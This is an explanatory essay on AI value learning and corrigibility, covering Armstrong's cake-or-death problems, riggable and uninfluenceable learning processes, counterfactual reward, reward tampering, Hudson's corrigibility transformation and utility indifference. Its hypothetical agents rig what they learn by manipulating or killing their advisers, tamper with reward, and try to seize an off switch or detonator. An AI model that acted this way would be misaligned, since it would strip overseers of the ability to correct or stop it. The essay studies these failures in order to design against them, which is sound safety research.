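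Ordinary beliefs already have the property that the last column requires. Take an agent that is about to hear an answer relevant to some hypothesis H. Its expected probability for H after hearing the answer is

P(H | "cake") × P("cake") + P(H | "death") × P("death")

= P(H and "cake") + P(H and "death")

= P(H)

An agent that updates by Bayes' rule can't expect its belief to move in a particular direction on average. The Alignment Forum's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* explains that a high probability of weak evidence one way has to balance a low probability of strong evidence the other way. If an agent's belief is at 55% and has a 90% chance of rising to 60%, it must also have a 10% chance of falling to 10%.

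Armstrong connects this to the *reflection principle* of the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, which says roughly that if you know what your probabilities will be later, you should have those probabilities now. He wants the same for values. In symbols, for every candidate u and every action a,

E[P(C(u) | a)] = P(C(u))

The condition still allows the agent to change its mind completely. In the original case, asking moves P(C(u_c)) from 0.5 to either 0 or 1, which average to 0.5. In the sophisticated case, asking is certain to move it to 1 and not asking leaves it at 0.5, which breaks the condition.

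The condition applies only to correctness, so the chess program can know that the command would install the constant 1 without having to start valuing it. If its designers had made it treat the command as proof that the constant 1 is correct, the program would violate the condition unless it was already certain that the constant 1 is correct.

*Value learning ultrasophisticated cake or death*, a 2014 post by Armstrong, points out that this way of writing the condition gives too much weight to doing nothing, which is also an action. It instead requires the expected correctness of u to be the same for any two actions. If asking would certainly lead the agent to value cake, not asking must also certainly lead it to value cake.

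The last column of the table illustrates I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free evidence can't lower a rational agent's expected utility. An agent that has heard the answer can choose a different option for each answer, instead of having to choose one option for both. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) lists the theorem's assumptions, including that the agent's actions don't change the probabilities of the states it is uncertain about. The sophisticated problem violates this assumption because asking changes the probability that cake is correct.

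London and Mohseni prove a related result about values, using their own reflection principle, which requires the value an agent now gives an act to equal the value it expects to give that act after thinking about it more carefully. They imagine an arborist and a baker who both want a rare orange. Suppose, with invented figures, that the arborist values a share at 5, then realises that a share with the seeds would be worth 8 to her and a share without them 2. If she thinks the two equally likely, the average is still 5, but now she can ask for the seeds. The baker mostly wants the rind, so both can gain. They show that under broad conditions, refining one's values like this has positive expected utility. The result covers only people working out in more detail what they already endorse, not the changes that L. A. Paul calls transformative.

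### Why Bayesian updating isn't enough

The agent in the sophisticated problem updates by Bayes' rule, so it is puzzling that it can break a condition that follows from Bayes' rule. *Conservation of expected moral evidence clarified*, another of Armstrong's 2014 posts, explains this with a child who wants to steal a cookie. The child suspects that any parent would say stealing is wrong, so it steals the cookie without asking. Suppose it values the possible outcomes as follows:

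- Not stealing the cookie is worth 0.
- Stealing it without having been told not to is worth 1.
- Stealing it after being told not to is worth −1.

The child's preferences are consistent, and it acts on them rationally. It is also right that asking would change how bad the theft is, because its values make this depend on what a parent has said. Beliefs obey the condition only when they concern things the agent's choices don't affect. For example, a person can't change how many pulsars were in the galaxy last year, so no decision can shift their expected estimate of that number. But their decisions do shift their estimate of what they will do in the next ten seconds.

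Armstrong's condition is therefore a requirement beyond Bayesian rationality. To meet it, designers must make the agent treat which values are correct as a fact its actions can't change, like how pulsars behaved last year. Armstrong says the condition would hold automatically if morality were real and objective, and a commenter adds that morality would also have to be immutable.

Another commenter thinks being told may sometimes matter. In many moral systems based on authority, disobeying a direct order is wrong whatever the order says. A manager might pay staff by their sales and avoid asking how they make them, knowing that he would have to forbid certain methods if anyone asked him about them. On this view, asking him changes what the staff are permitted to do. A designer could allow for this by giving disobedience its own penalty and applying the condition only to the rest of the morality,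 but would have to decide which parts concern disobedience.

### When the moral option is the hard one

An agent can satisfy this condition and still avoid learning. Suppose it can make either three of one thing or one of the other. It doesn't yet know which is "easy" (three) and which is "hard" (one), but it will find out before it has to choose. It assigns probability 0.5 to each of u_c and u_d. Without further advice, it will make three of whichever is easy, for an expected utility of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

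Now suppose a reliable source will tell the agent, if it asks, that the moral option is the hard one. Once the agent finds out which option is hard, it will make one unit of that option, for a utility of 1. It therefore prefers not to ask.

The advice treats cake and death symmetrically. Cake is equally likely to be hard or easy whether or not the agent hears the advice, so the expected value of P(C(u_c)) stays at 0.5 and the condition holds. But the advice changes how correctness is linked to difficulty. After the advice, P(C(u_c)) is 0 if cake is easy and 1 if cake is hard.

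Armstrong therefore requires the equality to hold given every fact h:

E[P(C(u) | h, a)] = P(C(u) | h)

Let h be "death is easy". If the agent asks, it will conclude that death isn't the moral option, so P(C(u_d) | h, ask) = 0. The condition then requires P(C(u_d) | h) to be 0 even if the agent doesn't ask. The agent then bakes one cake whether or not it asks, and asking and not asking are both worth 1.

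The 2014 version of the example is less convincing. In it, the agent makes a single attempt at one cake or one death. The easy task always succeeds and the hard one succeeds 10% of the time. An uninformed agent picks at random, so its expected utility is 0.55 × 0.5 = 0.275. If it overhears that the true morality favors the hard task, its expected utility is at most 0.1, and *Value learning ultrasophisticated cake or death* concludes that the agent would rather have manipulated or murdered the speaker.

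A commenter replies that bad news lowers anyone's expectations without giving them a reason to avoid hearing it. The numbers support this if the agent doesn't know in advance what it will hear. Before it finds out which task is which, "hard" leaves it with 0.05 and "easy" with 0.5, which average to exactly 0.275, so it loses nothing on average by listening. The problem arises only when the agent can predict the statement but its values don't change until someone says it. Armstrong addresses this case in the comments: "being told is not the same as knowing we would be told."

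### Whether this is only a fixed utility function

A commenter on Dewey's post observes that the inner sum depends on nothing except w. The formula can therefore be rewritten with a single function,

U\*(w) = Σ_u u(w) × P(C(u) | w)

and the agent simply maximises the expected value of U\*. In Cake or Death, U\* is 1 for asking and baking a cake, 3 for asking and causing three deaths, and 1.5 for causing three deaths without asking. *Value learners & wireheading* makes the same criticism of Dewey's 2011 version, in which utilities depend on the whole history of actions and observations. Making the utility function change with the history just produces another function of the history.

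That post also gives an example in which the two descriptions are clearly equivalent. A drone has to bring you a sandwich but doesn't know whether you are at home or at work. It could start out evenly split between wanting to go to your home and wanting to go to your workplace, and make a small effort to learn which want is correct. Or it could have the fixed goal of bringing the sandwich to wherever you are. In either case, it checks your location first.

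Armstrong accepts the criticism in the comments on his 2014 post *Proper value learning through indifference*. He says that every value-learning agent he has considered that passes the naive test is equivalent to an agent with one fixed utility function over all possible universes. The cookie-stealing child also has a fixed utility function. Armstrong doubts this is a useful way to think about value-learning agents, because "don't manipulate your own moral changes" isn't a natural requirement for such a function.

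Under this proposal, the agent is still an ordinary present-value agent, with U\* as its goal and the usual reason to protect it. It will accept a correction to its view of cake if U\* makes that view depend on what programmers say, but it may resist a correction to P(C(u) | w) itself. Designers who define correctness badly are therefore no better off than designers who choose a bad utility function. The condition is still useful as a test of which U\* to build. When the agent knows that the programmer would say "cake", the condition lowers the value of causing three deaths without asking from 1.5 to 0, and raises the value of baking a cake without asking from 0.5 to 1.

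### What a "world" contains

A commenter on *Cake, or death!* found the sophisticated problem puzzling, because an agent that has worked out that the programmer will answer "cake" seems to have enough evidence to conclude that it is in the "cake" world. Armstrong replied that an agent that doesn't ask is in neither of the worlds where the programmer answers. He uses "world" to mean everything that actually happens, so this agent is in a third world, where the programmer never answers.

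The commenter had been using "world" differently. In decision theory, a possible world can specify what *would* happen under each strategy the agent might follow. The world where the agent doesn't ask then divides into two, one where the programmer would have said "cake" and one where the programmer would have said "death". If P(C(u) | w) is determined by the answer the programmer would have given, an agent that can predict "cake" already knows cake is correct. Three deaths without asking are then worth 0, and the sophisticated problem disappears.

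This is a good reply to the example, but a richer idea of a world only makes it possible to use the better definition of correctness. The child could know exactly what its parents would have said and still hold that stealing is wrong only if they have said so. Someone has to choose a rule that also counts answers the parents would have given but didn't.

The designers also have to say which of the programmer's answers counts. Armstrong describes how an agent could get different answers by asking a tired person, asking a leading question or choosing a convenient example. People tend to judge diverting a train so that it kills someone differently from pushing someone in front of it, though the two cases are formally similar. "What the programmer would have said" is therefore incomplete unless the designers specify the question and the circumstances in which the programmer hears it.

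Commenters on *Proper value learning through indifference* dispute at length how serious this is. One sees no need for a special condition. In this commenter's view, the agent should have ordinary beliefs about what is valuable, and it could no more change those facts by controlling the evidence it sees than it could change physical facts. Even a rudimentary model of people would include that they call something bad because they don't want it. If the agent forces someone to call something bad, the statement is no longer evidence of what that person wants, so the agent gains nothing by forcing it.

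Armstrong replies that moral facts aren't physical facts. Under the rule that X is bad if and only if a human says so, an agent that wants to do X can kill all the humans before they speak. A better rule would refer to what humans would have said "freely, unpressured and unmanipulated", but then someone has to define those words. The commenter answers that describing one environment without pressure would be enough, and that this doesn't require defining pressure. Another participant thinks it may be hard to tell where an agent's influence enters a model of something as complicated as a person's mind.

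The commenter's approach works for an agent that understands people well enough to separate what they want from what they say. A further comment explains that designers might not be able to rely on this approach, because during development they may only be able to point the AI to something simple, such as the contents of an input field they control. The AI can affect that field, so its beliefs about the field don't automatically satisfy the condition.

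### Whether anyone can build such an agent

Armstrong writes that it "isn't clear how to design such an agent". He suggests starting with rough probabilities for facts and for correctness, then adjusting them until the equalities hold. He doesn't know whether this can be done in general, or whether a few extreme values would distort the result.

A commenter on *Cake, or death!* proposes that an agent with a single adviser should use the same probabilities when it doesn't ask as it would expect to have after asking. With several advisers, it is less obvious which probabilities to use. Suppose the agent knows that one programmer would say "cake" and another would say "death", and that it can ask only one of them. If it fully trusts whichever one it asks, P(C(u_c)) will be 1 after asking the first and 0 after asking the second. Changing the probability it uses when it asks nobody won't make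 those two values equal. The designers would have to stop the agent from fully trusting whichever programmer it asks, and decide how much each programmer's opinion counts whether or not the agent hears it.

Armstrong also suspects that the condition is too strong to be useful if it covers every fact h, because some facts depend on the agent's own choice. For example, if h is "the agent hears the word cake", h may be impossible when the agent doesn't ask, so a probability given h would have no clear meaning. His 2014 version covered only facts that are independent of the actions being compared, and in 2015 he acknowledged that some restriction of this kind may be necessary. The 2020 definitions of riggable and uninfluenceable learning also address this problem.

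*Value learners & wireheading* suggests a less exact approach, using the example of a program that flags pictures of the number 9 and learns from human corrections. In the post's thought experiment, the program might press a magic button that rewrites human brains if this led people to approve of whatever it flagged. The post proposes having the program predict future corrections with a model that leaves out the program's own influence on them. The model doesn't need to be accurate, though the post calls this "a sort of weird doublethink".

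Even an agent that met the full condition might not learn as much as its designers would like. It would look for information about its values only when that information could improve its decisions. Armstrong thinks it may be wise to give a new agent an extra desire to learn, but the agent would then no longer meet the condition. It might avoid someone with a contrary opinion so as not to unlearn what others had taught it.

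In the comments on *Proper value learning through indifference*, a reader points out that the agent in that post violates the condition, because it keeps acting on its old values even when it knows they will change tomorrow. Armstrong agrees that an ideal moral reasoner couldn't predict such a change. He writes that he hadn't been able to guarantee this, so he had settled for an agent that doesn't care whether its values change.

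## Requiring that no action can steer what is learned

Armstrong never settled which facts his condition on expected correctness should cover. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) replace it with two definitions that designers can apply to any rule for working out what an agent should value. They consider an agent that learns its reward function while already acting on it, so it can influence the people it learns from.

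In their model, the agent takes n actions, receives n observations and then stops. The full record is a *complete history*, h_n. A reward function, R, gives every complete history a number, so it does the job that u has done so far. A *learning process* is any rule that turns a complete history into probabilities for reward functions:

P(R | h_n)

The term "learning process" covers many things that people wouldn't normally call learning. Asking a programmer and believing the answer is a learning process, but so is valuing whatever a piece of paper says when the agent can write on the paper itself.

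The agent tries to score well by whichever function it ends up with. A policy π is therefore worth

V(π) = Σ_h P(h_n | π) × Σ_R P(R | h_n) × R(h_n)

This is the correctness formula from the previous section, with complete histories in place of worlds. The inner sum again reduces to a single function of the history. Armstrong and colleagues point out that nobody can tell from that single function whether the process behind it was a good one, so their definitions apply to the process:

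- A process is *unriggable* if the agent's policy makes no difference to the reward function it should expect to end up with. Starting from any history so far, the average of the final reward functions, weighted by their probabilities, is the same for every policy. A process that fails this test is *riggable*.
- A process is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function depends only on the environment, and the history matters only as evidence about which environment the agent is in.

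In symbols, with μ for an environment, an uninfluenceable process is one that fits the equation

P(R | h_n) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h_n)

The first definition starts only from histories that the agent could already have seen, so it avoids the problem of facts that may be impossible under one of the actions. An earlier post, *reward function learning the learning process*, split unriggability into two requirements. The agent's present probability for each reward function had to match the probability it expected to have later, and this present probability couldn't depend on the agent's policy. In the post's example, a designer who keeps the final verdicts fixed can satisfy either requirement but not both. The second definition goes back to *Uninfluenceable learning agents*, which requires the result to depend only on an outside fact that the agent doesn't control.

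### One question and three priors

A child choosing between two careers will ask one parent, "banker or doctor?", and the answer will settle the choice. Banking is easier to do well in, so the banker reward function, R_B, gives 10 and the doctor reward function, R_D, gives 1, whichever parent the child asks.

There are four possible environments. In BB both parents would answer "banker", in BD the mother would answer "banker" and the father "doctor", and DB and DD follow the same pattern. The rule for learning stays the same throughout. Only the child's beliefs about its parents differ:

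| What the child believes beforehand | Chance of R_B if it asks its mother | Chance of R_B if it asks its father | The process is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BB or DD, equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable |
| All four equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Certainly BD | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

In the first row the parents agree, so the question has an answer before the child asks it, and either parent will reveal it.

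In the last row, the child knows that its parents disagree and which of them holds which view, so choosing which parent to ask fixes the reward function with certainty. Asking the mother is worth 10 and asking the father is worth 1, so the child asks its mother and becomes a banker. It learns nothing by asking, because it already knew both answers.

The process in the middle row is still influenceable, even though the child can't push the odds either way. Suppose some rule did assign reward functions to environments. If the mother answers "banker", BB and BD remain equally likely and the child is certain of R_B, so the rule must assign R_B to both. If the father answers "doctor", DD and BD remain equally likely and the child is certain of R_D, so the rule must assign R_D to both. BD would then need two different reward functions, so no such rule exists. When the parents disagree, the child's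 choice of which parent to ask determines the reward function, though the child doesn't know in advance which one it will be.

More generally, the chance of hearing "banker" is P(BB) + P(BD) if the child asks its mother and P(BB) + P(DB) if it asks its father. These are equal only when BD and DB are equally likely. If the child thought BD had a 30% chance and DB a 20% chance, asking its mother instead of its father would raise the chance of R_B by 10 percentage points. That is worth 0.1 × (10 − 1) = 0.9, so the child would have a reason to ask her.

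### Facts that the agent can only discover

Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. Suppose the agent has seen history h_m and is about to follow policy π. The probability it should expect to end up giving to R is

Σ_h P(h_n | h_m, π) × P(R | h_n)

= Σ_μ P(R | μ) × Σ_h P(h_n | h_m, π) × P(μ | h_n)

= Σ_μ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h_m)

The first step uses the definition of uninfluenceable. The second uses the ordinary rule that an agent can't expect its own beliefs about a fact to shift in a particular direction. The policy π does not appear in the last line, so no policy can change the result.

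The converse doesn't hold, and Armstrong and colleagues use a game of chess to show why this matters. A coin toss decides which side the agent plays. On heads it plays white and gets a reward of 1 if white wins. On tails it plays black and gets the opposite reward function. Before the toss, the agent can take an action called "invert", which swaps the two reward functions without changing which side it will play.

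The agent has a 50% chance of ending up with each reward function whether or not it inverts, so the process is unriggable. But if it inverts, it gets its reward when its own side fails to win. Losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent inverts and then loses. Inverting doesn't change the average over heads and tails, because it changes only which result the agent wants for the side it plays.

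The previous section's agent, which avoided hearing that the moral option was the hard one, had the same kind of process. Advice left the overall odds at 50% but changed which function went with which circumstances. Requiring the process to be uninfluenceable rules out both cases. With an ordinary coin, "heads" describes the same environment whether or not the agent has inverted, so heads must lead to the same reward function either way.

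### Turning an unriggable process into an uninfluenceable one

As a partial converse, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart, possibly with a different set of environments (Theorem 4 of the 2020 paper). The two give the same probability to every observation and the same average reward function after every complete history, so an agent would behave identically under either.

The proof builds the counterpart from all the deterministic environments, meaning those in which each sequence of actions leads to exactly one sequence of observations. There are usually many more of these than there are histories, so there is a lot of freedom in assigning reward functions to them. For the child who thinks all four combinations equally likely, one assignment that works is:

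- BB gets 1.5 R_B − 0.5 R_D.
- DD gets 1.5 R_D − 0.5 R_B.
- BD and DB both get 0.5 R_B + 0.5 R_D.

If the mother answers "banker", BB and BD are equally likely, and the average of their functions is R_B. The same holds for the other three answers. But the function for BB penalizes success as a doctor, which neither parent had in mind.

A follow-up post, *why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable*, gives a counterpart that is easier to picture. A ghost has its own opinion about the child's career. It possesses whichever parent the child chooses and gives the answer. There are now only two environments, one for each opinion the ghost might have, and the child's choice of parent doesn't affect the answer. The probabilities of what the child will see and hear are the same as before.

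The post uses the ghost to show that unriggable processes of the other kind are unstable. Suppose the child finds its mother's diary and concludes that she is 90% likely to say "banker", while its father is still 50% likely to say it. BD now has a 45% chance and DB a 5% chance, and the child can steer the result by asking its mother. If the child finds the ghost's diary instead, the odds change by the same amount for both parents. Strictly, a process that allows the child to find its mother's diary was riggable all along, since the definition covers every history the child might reach. A process stays unriggable as information comes in only by coincidence or because all the answers depend on one underlying fact.

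Theorem 4 doesn't make an unriggable process safe, because its uninfluenceable counterpart produces the same behaviour. In the chess case, one counterpart is a world where a hidden fact already determines which colour the agent should want to win, and "invert" changes which side the agent plays. The agent can't control the reward function in this world, but it still arranges to play the losing side. Whether a process is uninfluenceable depends on which environments the agent believes in, so the condition protects designers only if those environments resemble the real one.

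### Giving up reward for certain

A riggable process can lead an agent to do something that is worse by every reward function it might adopt. Take the child who is certain of BD, and add a penalty of 1 for asking the mother, which applies under both functions:

| | Score by R_B | Score by R_D |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 |

Asking the father is better by 1 whichever function is right. But the child will end up with R_B and score 9 if it asks its mother, and with R_D and score 1 if it asks its father, so it asks its mother. It would still ask her with any penalty below 9.

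Armstrong and colleagues call this *sacrificing reward with certainty*. One policy does this relative to another when, under every reward function the process could select, its best possible result is worse than the other's worst possible result.

An agent with an unriggable learning process provably never chooses a policy that is certain to score lower than another under every reward function. Suppose it did. For each reward function, there is a threshold above anything the worse policy can score and below anything the better one can. The better policy's expected score is then above its average threshold, and the worse policy's is below its own. The thresholds can be extended to mixtures of reward functions so that the average threshold depends only on the average reward function. Because the process is unriggable, both policies lead to the same average reward function and so have the same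 average threshold. The better policy therefore has the higher value, and the agent would not have chosen the worse one.

Theorem 7 adds that a process is riggable if and only if its reward functions can be relabelled so that the agent's best policy sacrifices reward with certainty. Relabelling replaces the reward functions but leaves the rest of the process unchanged, including how it mixes them. The proof finds a point where two actions lead to different average functions. It then picks new functions that all score the second action 1 higher than the first, but chooses them so that taking the second action leads to an average function with lower scores overall. For the parents who disagree, the new banker function could give 1 for asking the mother and 2 for asking the father, and the new doctor function −1 and 0. If the agent asks its mother, it learns the banker function and gets 1. If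 it asks its father, it learns the doctor function and gets 0. It therefore asks its mother, even though both functions give a higher score for asking the father.

Theorem 7 shows only that the sacrifice happens under *some* choice of reward functions, which needn't be the designers' choice. If R_B and R_D were equally easy to satisfy, for example, a child who could pick its own answer would gain nothing by doing so. But the theorem does mean that designers can't make a riggable process safe from such sacrifices by looking only at how it selects reward functions, because they also have to know what the functions reward.

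### Asking what people would have said

Armstrong and colleagues describe a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. Suppose a new agent is told to maximise the reward function that someone sealed in an envelope an hour ago. The agent can't change what is in the envelope. If it is told instead to maximise whatever reward function the envelope *will* contain in an hour, it can write that function itself. But if it is told to maximise the one the envelope would have contained in an hour had nobody switched the agent on, writing its own gains it nothing, because what it writes is no evidence of what people would have written without it.

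The general version uses a fixed *default policy*, which the designers choose. For each environment, the agent works out which histories the default policy would have produced and which reward functions the original process would have drawn from them:

P(R | μ) = Σ_h P(h_n | default policy, μ) × P(R | h_n)

What the agent would have learned under a default policy depends on the environment and on that policy, which the agent doesn't choose, so the resulting learning process is uninfluenceable. If the default is to ask the mother, the agent should value whatever she would have said, even if it never asks her or asks the father instead.

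The repair was tested on a grid of four squares by three. The agent can step north to money, worth 10 under R_B, or south to a stethoscope, worth 1 under R_D. The father is one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east, and every move costs 0.1. When the agent enters a parent's square, that parent tells it which reward function is correct. Until then, an ordinary agent treats the two as equally likely to be correct, whatever it can predict about its parents. The counterfactual agent's default is to go to the mother, so her answer counts as correct. Both agents learned by Q-learning, and each set-up ran 1,000 times.

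| What the parents will say | What the ordinary agent learns to do | Score it expects | Its score by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
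| Both the same, either answer equally likely | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the ordinary agent knows what its mother will say, but that knowledge doesn't count until it hears her answer, so it walks to her and back, losing 0.4 in reward. Going straight to the money would have earned more under both reward functions, so this is also a case of sacrificing reward with certainty.

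The second row shows a more serious problem. The agent knows that either parent would send it for the stethoscope, so it doesn't ask. Its values stay evenly split, which makes the money worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9 to it. The trip for the money earns nothing under the function that both parents would have given it, and loses 0.1 for the move.

In the third row, the agent asks its father because he is nearer. This does no harm when the parents agree. They disagree half the time, and then the agent fetches the wrong thing and scores −0.3, which lowers its average score to 2.45. The process is unriggable, so this loss doesn't come from rigging.

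These environments are simple enough to solve by hand, and the experiments mainly confirm that a standard algorithm finds the expected behaviour. The repair stops the agent from choosing its own authority, but someone else must still choose a good one, and the scores depend on that choice. Here the mother is the authority. With the father as the default, the ordinary agent in the third row would have scored a perfect 5.2, while the one in the first row would have brought home the money instead of the stethoscope, scoring −0.5 where 0.9 was possible. In the second and fourth rows the parents agree, so the choice makes no difference.

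### Which paths lead to reward

The reward-tampering paper by Everitt and colleagues uses diagrams to reach the same two ideas. In a *causal influence diagram*, squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the quantities it tries to maximise, and circles for everything else. Solid arrows show what affects what, and dotted arrows show what the agent knows when it decides.

The agent can have a reason to influence something only if the diagram has a path of arrows that runs from one of the agent's decisions, through that thing, to one of the agent's rewards. If every path from that thing to the rewards passes through the agent's later decisions, the only reason to influence it is to make it more informative. A diagram can rule out an incentive in this way but can't establish one, because an arrow means only that one thing *may* affect another.

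For an ordinary reward maximiser, the diagram has a path from the agent's action through its later reward function to its reward. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves an extreme version of the result, in which an agent that can rewire itself to receive more than any genuine reward will always do so, whatever it believes about the world.

Everitt and colleagues describe two designs without that path. In *direct learning*, rewards depend on what the user really intends, which the agent can't observe or alter. It sees only data that the user provides. In their grid of rocks and diamonds, such an agent goes straight to the user to find out what to collect, provided it knows that the user's corrections are trustworthy. The ignoring agent described earlier accepted a correction only because the user was in its way.

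The second design, the counterfactual repair, is drawn as two copies of the same world. The agent acts in one copy, and the default policy acts in the other and determines the reward function. In the grid, the default policy is to walk to the user and stay there. An agent that has already learned how the user makes corrections can predict that following this policy would have led to a reward for diamonds, so it starts collecting them.

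Everitt and colleagues prove that in both designs the agent's only incentive is to make its evidence more informative. The result requires versions of the three conditions they set for agents with a fixed goal, which in direct learning apply to the user's data. *The Veto Variable* (2026) slightly overstates the benefit of counterfactual evaluation when it cites it as a design condition that removes the incentive to tamper. Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent that wants better evidence might interrogate the user by force. It can also speed up its learning in other undesirable ways, because an uninfluenceable learning process only stops the agent from steering it toward a chosen answer.

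Another weakness of direct learning is that the designers have to supply the rule for how the user's data relates to the user's intentions. The agent can't learn this rule from experience because it never observes the intentions. One common rule assumes that users act more or less rationally in pursuit of what they want, but this no longer applies once the agent has tampered with the data. If the rule is wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction as uninformative.

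The counterfactual design doesn't need such a rule, but the agent must be able to predict how people would behave in a situation that never happened. It can learn to do this if people respond in the same stable way in both copies of the world. Even then, it may ignore a real correction that nobody would have made under the default policy. Suppose the agent starts breaking vases on its way to the diamonds, and the user, who had never thought about vases, tells it to stop. If the default policy is to stand beside the user, then under that policy no vase would have broken and the user would have said nothing about vases, so the agent keeps breaking them.

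### Deciding in advance

The vase example illustrates a general drawback, which Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion. A learning process that people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, because the agent's behaviour affects what modifications they make. To make the process unriggable, its designers must specify a great deal rigorously in advance. Even "ask a parent" requires exact definitions of "ask" and "parent". Armstrong and colleagues leave open whether a compromise could be almost unriggable but easier to specify and revise.

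The designers also need a default policy that gets useful answers from people, because both conditions hold trivially for an agent whose reward function never responds to anything. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) calls a reward function *uninformed* if it contains no information about the environment or the true reward, and gives the example of a randomly initialised neural network with no training on human feedback. An agent with that network as its reward function would pursue an arbitrary goal, and none of its actions could steer what it learns.

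Choosing the default is harder when people's values depend on what happens to them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a system that can turn a user, Bob, into a conspiracy theorist. Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy material, and his first exposure to it scores −100. After that he likes it, and each further exposure scores 100. If the system scores each moment by Bob's values at the time, it converts him in any interaction longer than two steps. If it scores everything by his initial values, it doesn't convert him, but if Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, it will show him conspiracy material forever. Carroll and colleagues call this problem "reward lock-in".

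A counterfactual agent whose default was to leave Bob alone would serve his natural values in both cases, because in this model he returns to them without further exposure. Whether that is good for Bob depends on what the influence is. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same mathematics could describe an influence that most people would welcome, and the default would then deprive Bob of an improvement. They compare eight definitions of alignment for changing preferences and find that each either encourages undesirable influence or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable behaviour. An uninfluenceable process needs to learn about a fact that doesn't depend on the agent's actions, and "what Bob values" may not be such a fact until somebody has decided which influences on him count.

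*Constructive Alignment* (2026) accepts that a system's actions will shape people's preferences, and limits this influence instead of trying to rule it out. People's *meta-preferences*, their preferences about how their own preferences should change, determine which policies the system may use. Within those limits, the system does its best for people's well-being. For instance, a person could permit persuasion by argument and forbid flattery, although both would count as steering under the 2020 definitions. The system still has to learn the meta-preferences, and if it can shape those too, the same problem arises for them.

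To keep the agent open to revision while it runs, Everitt and colleagues suggest combining uninfluenceable learning with an ignoring forecast of changes to the learning process. The agent would plan for what it might learn but have no reason to prevent people from replacing the way it learns. If the learning started to go wrong, they could switch it to a process that simply outputs the current reward function. This has the usual drawback of an ignoring forecast, which is that the agent wouldn't protect its learning process from accidents either.

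Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, changes what the agent gets its reward for. At each step the agent may reject any update to its goal, free of charge. Its reward is a prediction of how well its action would serve the original goal if it *did* reject updates, plus a small bonus for accepting them. The agent cares only about the reward for the present step. Suppose that an action is worth 10, that disabling the off switch first would cost 1, and that the bonus is 0.1:

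| | Reject updates | Accept updates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Act normally | 10 | 10.1 |
| Disable the off switch first | 9 | 9.1 |

Disabling the switch is a waste, because the prediction already assumes that no update will get through. The bonus then makes the agent prefer to accept an update. Hudson proves that this method works for any goal that doesn't value preventing updates for its own sake, and that under a further condition it doesn't reduce performance before an update arrives. The method doesn't deter the agent from blocking updates when it sacrifices nothing by doing so, which means designers have to make sure that disrupting the update channel requires a sacrifice.

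Under the 2020 definitions, this process is presumably riggable, since the agent's behaviour can affect which goal people give it next. But the agent gains nothing by steering their choice, because its reward doesn't depend on what it will value later. For the same reason, it has no built-in incentive to find out what they want. The direct learner goes to the user as soon as it can, whereas Hudson's agent would do so only if its original goal gave it a reason.

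## Compensating the agent for a change of values

Hudson's agent accepts new goals because its reward doesn't depend on what it will value later. An older approach, *utility indifference*, makes the agent's utility depend on its later values but adds a constant that cancels any gain or loss from the change. The agent still knows that the action leads to the new goal, but it has no reason to cause or prevent the change.

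### The detonator

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines an AI whose motives nobody fully understands. A person sits with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up the AI at the first sign of defection. An ordinary AI that planned to defect would first try to take control of the explosives or the person. For an AI that valued being blown up exactly as much as defecting successfully, taking control would only complicate its plan.

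The designers don't know how much the AI would value defecting, so they can't simply give destruction the same value. Instead, they make the explosion depend on a random event that almost always sets it off. For any history up to that event, let E₁ be the worlds where the explosives go off and E₀ the worlds where they fail. U(E₁) and U(E₀) are the AI's expected utilities in each. The designers leave its utility function alone in E₀, and in E₁ they replace u(w) with

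u(w) − U(E₁) + U(E₀)

The average of this over E₁ is U(E₁) − U(E₁) + U(E₀), which is U(E₀). Armstrong proves that, as a result, the AI's decisions before the random event don't depend on how likely the explosion is. The designers need to be able to alter the utility function but not to understand it.

He recommends a quantum measurement as the random event. If the AI could work out in advance that the explosives were certain to go off, calculating U(E₀) would mean dividing zero by zero.

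In *ai indifference through utility manipulation*, Armstrong warns of a risk in the seemingly simpler approach of making the AI believe that the explosives will never go off. An intelligent system might work out that people had tampered with its beliefs, and why. Since it would still prefer the explosives to fail, it might then change those beliefs back.

### Paying for a new goal

In *Proper value learning through indifference*, Armstrong first considers how to compensate a person for changing their behaviour. Suppose you give £10 a day to a malaria charity, and you think a pound given to Oxfam does a tenth as much good. If someone else gives £9 to the malaria charity, you can switch your £10 to Oxfam and lose nothing by your own values. A designer can similarly compensate an agent for a change of values by giving it enough extra utility to offset what it would lose by its current values.

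His first formula calculated the compensation from the old values alone, and it failed when the new utility function was the old one minus 10. The agent would act the same way under either function, so the formula gave it no compensation. But every outcome would score 10 less after the change, so the agent would resist it. If the new function were the old one plus 10, the agent would give up as much as 10 units to get it.

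The corrected rule, which Armstrong published in 2015, subtracts what the agent expects to score by the *new* function. When its goal changes from u to v, its utility function becomes

v − E(v | u→v) + E(u | u→u) + C

Here u→v means that the change happens and u→u means that it fails. E(v | u→v) is what the agent expects to score by v if it changes, and E(u | u→u) is what it expects to score by u if it doesn't. C is the sum of the constants from earlier changes.

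Suppose an agent that has never changed its utility function expects a utility of 10, measured by u, if it keeps u, and 3, measured by v, if it changes to v. After the change, its function is v − 3 + 10, or v + 7. It therefore expects 3 + 7 = 10 if it changes, the same as if it keeps u.

The cancellation doesn't depend on these numbers. Given that the change happens, the expected value of the new function is

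E(v | u→v) − E(v | u→v) + E(u | u→u) + C = E(u | u→u) + C

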